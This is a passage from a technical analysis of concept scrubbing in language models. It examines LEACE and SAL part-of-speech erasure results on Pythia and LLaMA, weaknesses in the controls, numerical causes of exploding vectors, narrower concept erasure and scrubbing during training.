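| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
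| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing a random subspace made little difference, while LEACE more than doubled the loss of every model. Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. SAL increased the loss even more, which they think is because it also harms other useful features. They point out that if they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated the effect of part of speech.

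### Do the models rely on part of speech that heavily?

The difference between the last column and the first is the benefit a model gets from reading the context. For LLaMA 7B it is 2.21 bits per byte, and LEACE removed 47% of it. The share rises to 53% for LLaMA 13B and 59% for LLaMA 30B. For three of the four Pythia models it exceeds 100%, because after LEACE they predict worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. After SAL, all seven models predict worse than this baseline.

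A loss of information can't explain such a result by itself. A predictor that makes the best use of the edited vectors can always predict from token frequencies, however little information the vectors contain. At least 0.54 of the 3.20 bits for Pythia 12B, and 0.91 of the 3.57 for Pythia 6.9B, must therefore come from the network responding badly to its edited inputs. The frozen weights suit vectors whose averages differ between nouns and verbs. When those averages coincide at every block, the network may make confident but wrong predictions.

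This kind of damage could also occur below the frequency baseline, so it may account for some of LLaMA's increase. The comparison with SAL supports this. Both methods guarantee that the tags are linearly guarded on the fitting data, but SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE raised it by 1.04. So most of SAL's damage is a side effect of how it edits the vectors. LEACE's side effects are probably smaller, but the experiment doesn't measure them.

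(The SAL comparison also mixes two differences, since SAL both projects orthogonally and shifts the mean. An orthogonal projection with LEACE's constant would show how much each contributes.)

One could estimate the side effects of the edits by leaving them in place and retraining only the output layer, or a few constants per block. Any resulting drop in the loss would mean that this part of the damage had come from a mismatch between the weights and the edited vectors. Retraining the whole network would reduce the loss further, but the network could also learn new ways to encode part of speech.

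### What the random control leaves out

As in the BERT experiment, the random control matches the number of dimensions that LEACE removes, but not the size of the edit.

With 18 tags, LEACE removes at most 17 dimensions. A random subspace of that size holds on average 2.2% of the variance in Pythia 160M, whose vectors have 768 numbers, but only 0.33% in Pythia 12B, whose vectors have 5,120. The damage from the random edits follows this pattern, falling from 0.09 bits for the smallest model to 0.01 or 0.02 for the other Pythia models and to an amount too small to see in the table for LLaMA. Because the control removes a smaller share of the variance in wider models, the lack of harm to the large models is weak evidence that an edit as big as LEACE's would also leave them unharmed.

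*LEACE* doesn't report the mean squared change for these models, so we can't tell how unequal the comparison was. It could be very unequal if the differences between parts of speech overlap with a dominant direction like the one Yamamoto and colleagues found in gemma3-4b.

The energy-matched random edits that Billa used for BERT would make a better control if they were matched separately at every layer. In a different setting, *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* compares LEACE with deleting the directions of greatest variance, choosing how many to delete so that both methods move the training vectors about equally far. Deleting those directions in a language model would be a harsh control, because they may matter for everything the model does. Using it alongside random directions would give a range for comparison.

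Even a control of the right size wouldn't show whether the models use part of speech or something correlated with it, such as word frequency. Erasing another 18-class label, such as the first letter of each word grouped into 18 sets, would at least show how much of the damage comes from making any set of class means equal at every block.

*LEACE* reports the language models' loss but no probe accuracy for the scrubbed vectors, so it is also unclear how thoroughly the edits erased the tags from the test text. The common tags were probably well hidden, because the edits were fitted on 4.2 million tokens. But a tag that makes up 0.1% of those tokens has only about 4,200 examples. By the earlier Gaussian calculation for a strong concept, an ideal linear attacker could still detect such a tag in LLaMA 7B's vectors with an AUROC of about 0.76.

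The experiment shows that these models' predictions depend on the directions in which parts of speech differ on average, but it doesn't establish that the increase in bits measures how much part of speech contributes to prediction.

### Exploding vectors

In early scrubbing experiments by Belrose and colleagues, vectors grew without limit until some models' output was no longer a valid number. SAL never caused this, because it uses an orthogonal projection, which can't lengthen a vector.

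As a remedy, they mix any $P$ that would increase the total variance with SAL's matrix $Q$,

$$P' = \alpha P + (1-\alpha)\,Q,$$

and choose $\alpha$ so that the total variance stays the same. This amounts to solving a quadratic equation, because

$$\operatorname{tr}(P'\Sigma P'^\top) = \alpha^2\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma P^\top) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma Q^\top) + (1-\alpha)^2\operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma Q^\top),$$

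where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the vectors. At $\alpha = 0$ the total variance is no larger than the original, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is larger, so a solution exists in between. According to *LEACE*, this stopped the explosions in practice.

An exact LEACE edit can't increase the total variance of the fitting data, because that total equals the variance the edit keeps plus the variance it removes. With exact edits, the remedy would therefore never take effect. Since it did help, at least some of the matrices that the software computed must have been inexact for the covariance used in the check.

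Shrinkage, which deliberately alters the covariance, is an obvious suspect. It turns out to be innocent. Suppose we compute $P$ from $\tilde\Sigma = \Sigma + \lambda I$, with $\lambda > 0$. (Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant, as shrinkage also does, doesn't change $P$.) The identity holds for $\tilde\Sigma$, so

$$\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma P^\top) = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lambda d - \operatorname{tr}\big((I-P)\tilde\Sigma(I-P)^\top\big) - \lambda\lVert P\rVert_F^2.$$

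The squared entries of a projection matrix add up to at least its rank, so if the edit removes $\ell$ dimensions, the last term is at least $\lambda(d-\ell)$. Because $\tilde\Sigma$ has a variance of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, the term before it is at least $\lambda\lVert I-P\rVert_F^2$, which is at least $\lambda\ell$. These two terms cancel the added $\lambda d$, so the total variance still can't grow.

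### Rounding errors and unusual inputs

Rounding errors remain a possible cause, because whitening magnifies errors in tiny variances. For example, let two uncorrelated coordinates both have variance 1, and let the class means differ along $(1, 3)$. The correct LEACE edit is an orthogonal projection, which lowers the total variance from 2 to 1. Now suppose numerical errors make the first variance look almost zero. LEACE then relies on the first coordinate alone, and its matrix is approximately

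$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -3 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This still sends $(1, 3)$ to zero, so a check of the erasure would pass. But the second coordinate becomes $x_2 - 3x_1$, which has variance 10, and the total variance rises from 2 to 10. An error this large is unlikely with only two ordinary coordinates, but it is more plausible in a model with thousands of dimensions, where some variances are many orders of magnitude smaller than others.

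In this example, the remedy sets $\alpha = 1/3$ and brings the total variance back to 2. The mean squared change falls from 10 to 2, but the orthogonal projection alone would have given 1. *LEACE* states that the mixture is never worse than SAL by this measure, because the error is a convex function of the matrix. That argument requires $P$ to have a smaller error than $Q$. This condition holds for the exact LEACE matrix, which never triggers the remedy, but it can fail when $P$ is inaccurate enough to trigger it.

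*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) takes more precautions when fitting LEACE. It computes the covariance in double precision, discards variances below $10^{-10}$ times the largest, and checks on the fitting data that the edit removes the covariance with the concept. Comparing the total variance before and after the edit would catch errors that the erasure check misses.

The explosions could also start with individual vectors that differ from most of the fitting data. With two classes, Aimoldin and colleagues write the LEACE matrix as $I - vq^\top$, where $v$ is the covariance with the label and $q^\top v = 1$. The most that this matrix can lengthen any vector is by the factor $\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert$. It equals 1 when $q$ and $v$ are parallel, and grows as they approach a right angle. If the largest variance is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the factor can be as high as

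$$\frac{\kappa + 1}{2\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

When the variances differ by a factor of a million, that is 500. The average over the fitting data hides this because few vectors there point in the dangerous direction. A few tokens with such vectors in new text could cause problems.

Later computations may make the growth worse. LLaMA's feed-forward layers multiply pairs of linear functions of their input, so a vector 300 times too long can make the products 90,000 times too large. Such products could overflow half precision, a common number format for running language models, in which the largest number is 65,504. *LEACE* doesn't say which format the experiments used, so overflow is only a possible explanation for the invalid outputs. The remedy would help if the total variance had also grown, but it doesn't limit how much a single vector can grow.

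### Narrower concepts

Belrose and colleagues wrote that scrubbing needed much more validation. They called for experiments that scrub concepts much narrower than part of speech and test whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, did part of this with a small network of three encoder and three decoder layers. They trained it from scratch on 80,000 artificial sentences, either to translate English into Japanese or to convert English into logical formulas. Phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects in training, but described indirect objects in the test, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

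The network got nearly every familiar sentence right, but only 47.0% of the new ones in translation and 55.3% in the formula task. Kumon and Yanaka then looked for a better-performing part of the network by training a mask that switches off some of its weights. The resulting subnetworks reached 91.4% and 91.2%.

To test whether these subnetworks used grammar, the researchers scrubbed two kinds of grammatical information: where phrases begin and end, and how words depend on one another. Removing either kind reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero, except when they removed dependencies in the translation task. They also scrubbed narrower concepts, such as the boundaries of phrases that describe an indirect object. They concluded that the subnetworks rely on grammar but also use a shortcut that doesn't depend on it.

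The near-zero scores are less informative than they look, because an answer counted as correct only if every token was right. If an edit reduced the accuracy for each token to 80%, a ten-token answer would be fully correct only 11% of the time. Erasing narrow concepts is a more informative test, because a network that uses grammar as expected should then fail on sentences with the relevant phrase but still handle others.

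Their labels also change what LEACE guarantees. A word can begin one phrase and end another, so each word has several yes/no labels instead of a single class. Zero covariance prevents a linear probe from detecting any one of these labels, but the probe might still detect a combination of them, such as words that both begin and end a phrase.

Each family of models needs its own scrubbing code, according to the project's README as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. The README lists only LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models, so trying scrubbing on other large models takes some programming.

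Scrubbing may not be the right tool for a concept such as uranium. Given labelled passages, LEACE can hide whether a passage is about uranium, but someone may instead want the model to lose its knowledge of the subject. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to do this by changing the model's parameters. It distinguishes this approach from LEACE and similar methods, which remove attributes from representations without changing the parameters.

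### Scrubbing during training

Belrose and colleagues wanted to apply scrubbing while training or fine-tuning a network, if narrower experiments succeeded. The network would then have to learn its task without linear access to a chosen concept, a restriction they call a conceptual constraint. They left open whether the network would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

The mathematics gives some reason to expect that it would. Training adjusts a network by following the gradient of the loss. If $y$ is the gradient with respect to an edited vector and we treat the edit as fixed, the gradient with respect to the original vector is $P^\top y$. Let $v$ be a direction that the edit removes, so that $Pv = 0$. Then

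$$v^\top P^\top y = (Pv)^\top y = 0.$$

The gradient that passes through the edit therefore never pushes the vectors along $v$, so moving the class means further apart in that direction does not reduce the loss. But the gradient can still change the vectors in other directions. In the noun–verb example, it could increase the distance between the nouns at ±2 and the verbs at 0. The next layer can then tell them apart by taking an absolute value. The next edit would remove the resulting difference in means, but the network could learn to store the concept as a difference in spread again.

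In the closest experiment, by Quirke and Belrose, image classifiers still learned the classes that LEACE had erased from the training images. Scrubbing every layer would be a stricter test, because the researchers edited only the input images, and the hidden layers could turn nonlinear traces back into linear ones.

It would also be harder to run. The vectors change with each training step, so the erasers would need constant refitting, and a single batch usually has too few examples to estimate a covariance matrix with thousands of rows. Averaging over many past batches gives a better estimate, but the network has changed since those batches were processed. The edits would also have to stay separate from the weights. They can be merged into the weights of a finished model, but if they were merged before fine-tuning, training could restore the missing directions.

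In a Transformer, the running vector provides another way around the constraint. Edits placed after the normalisation step do not change this vector, so a block could add information about the concept to it and the output layer could use that information directly. Preventing this would require another edit just before the output layer, or editing the running vector itself, where any growth in the vectors would carry over from block to block.
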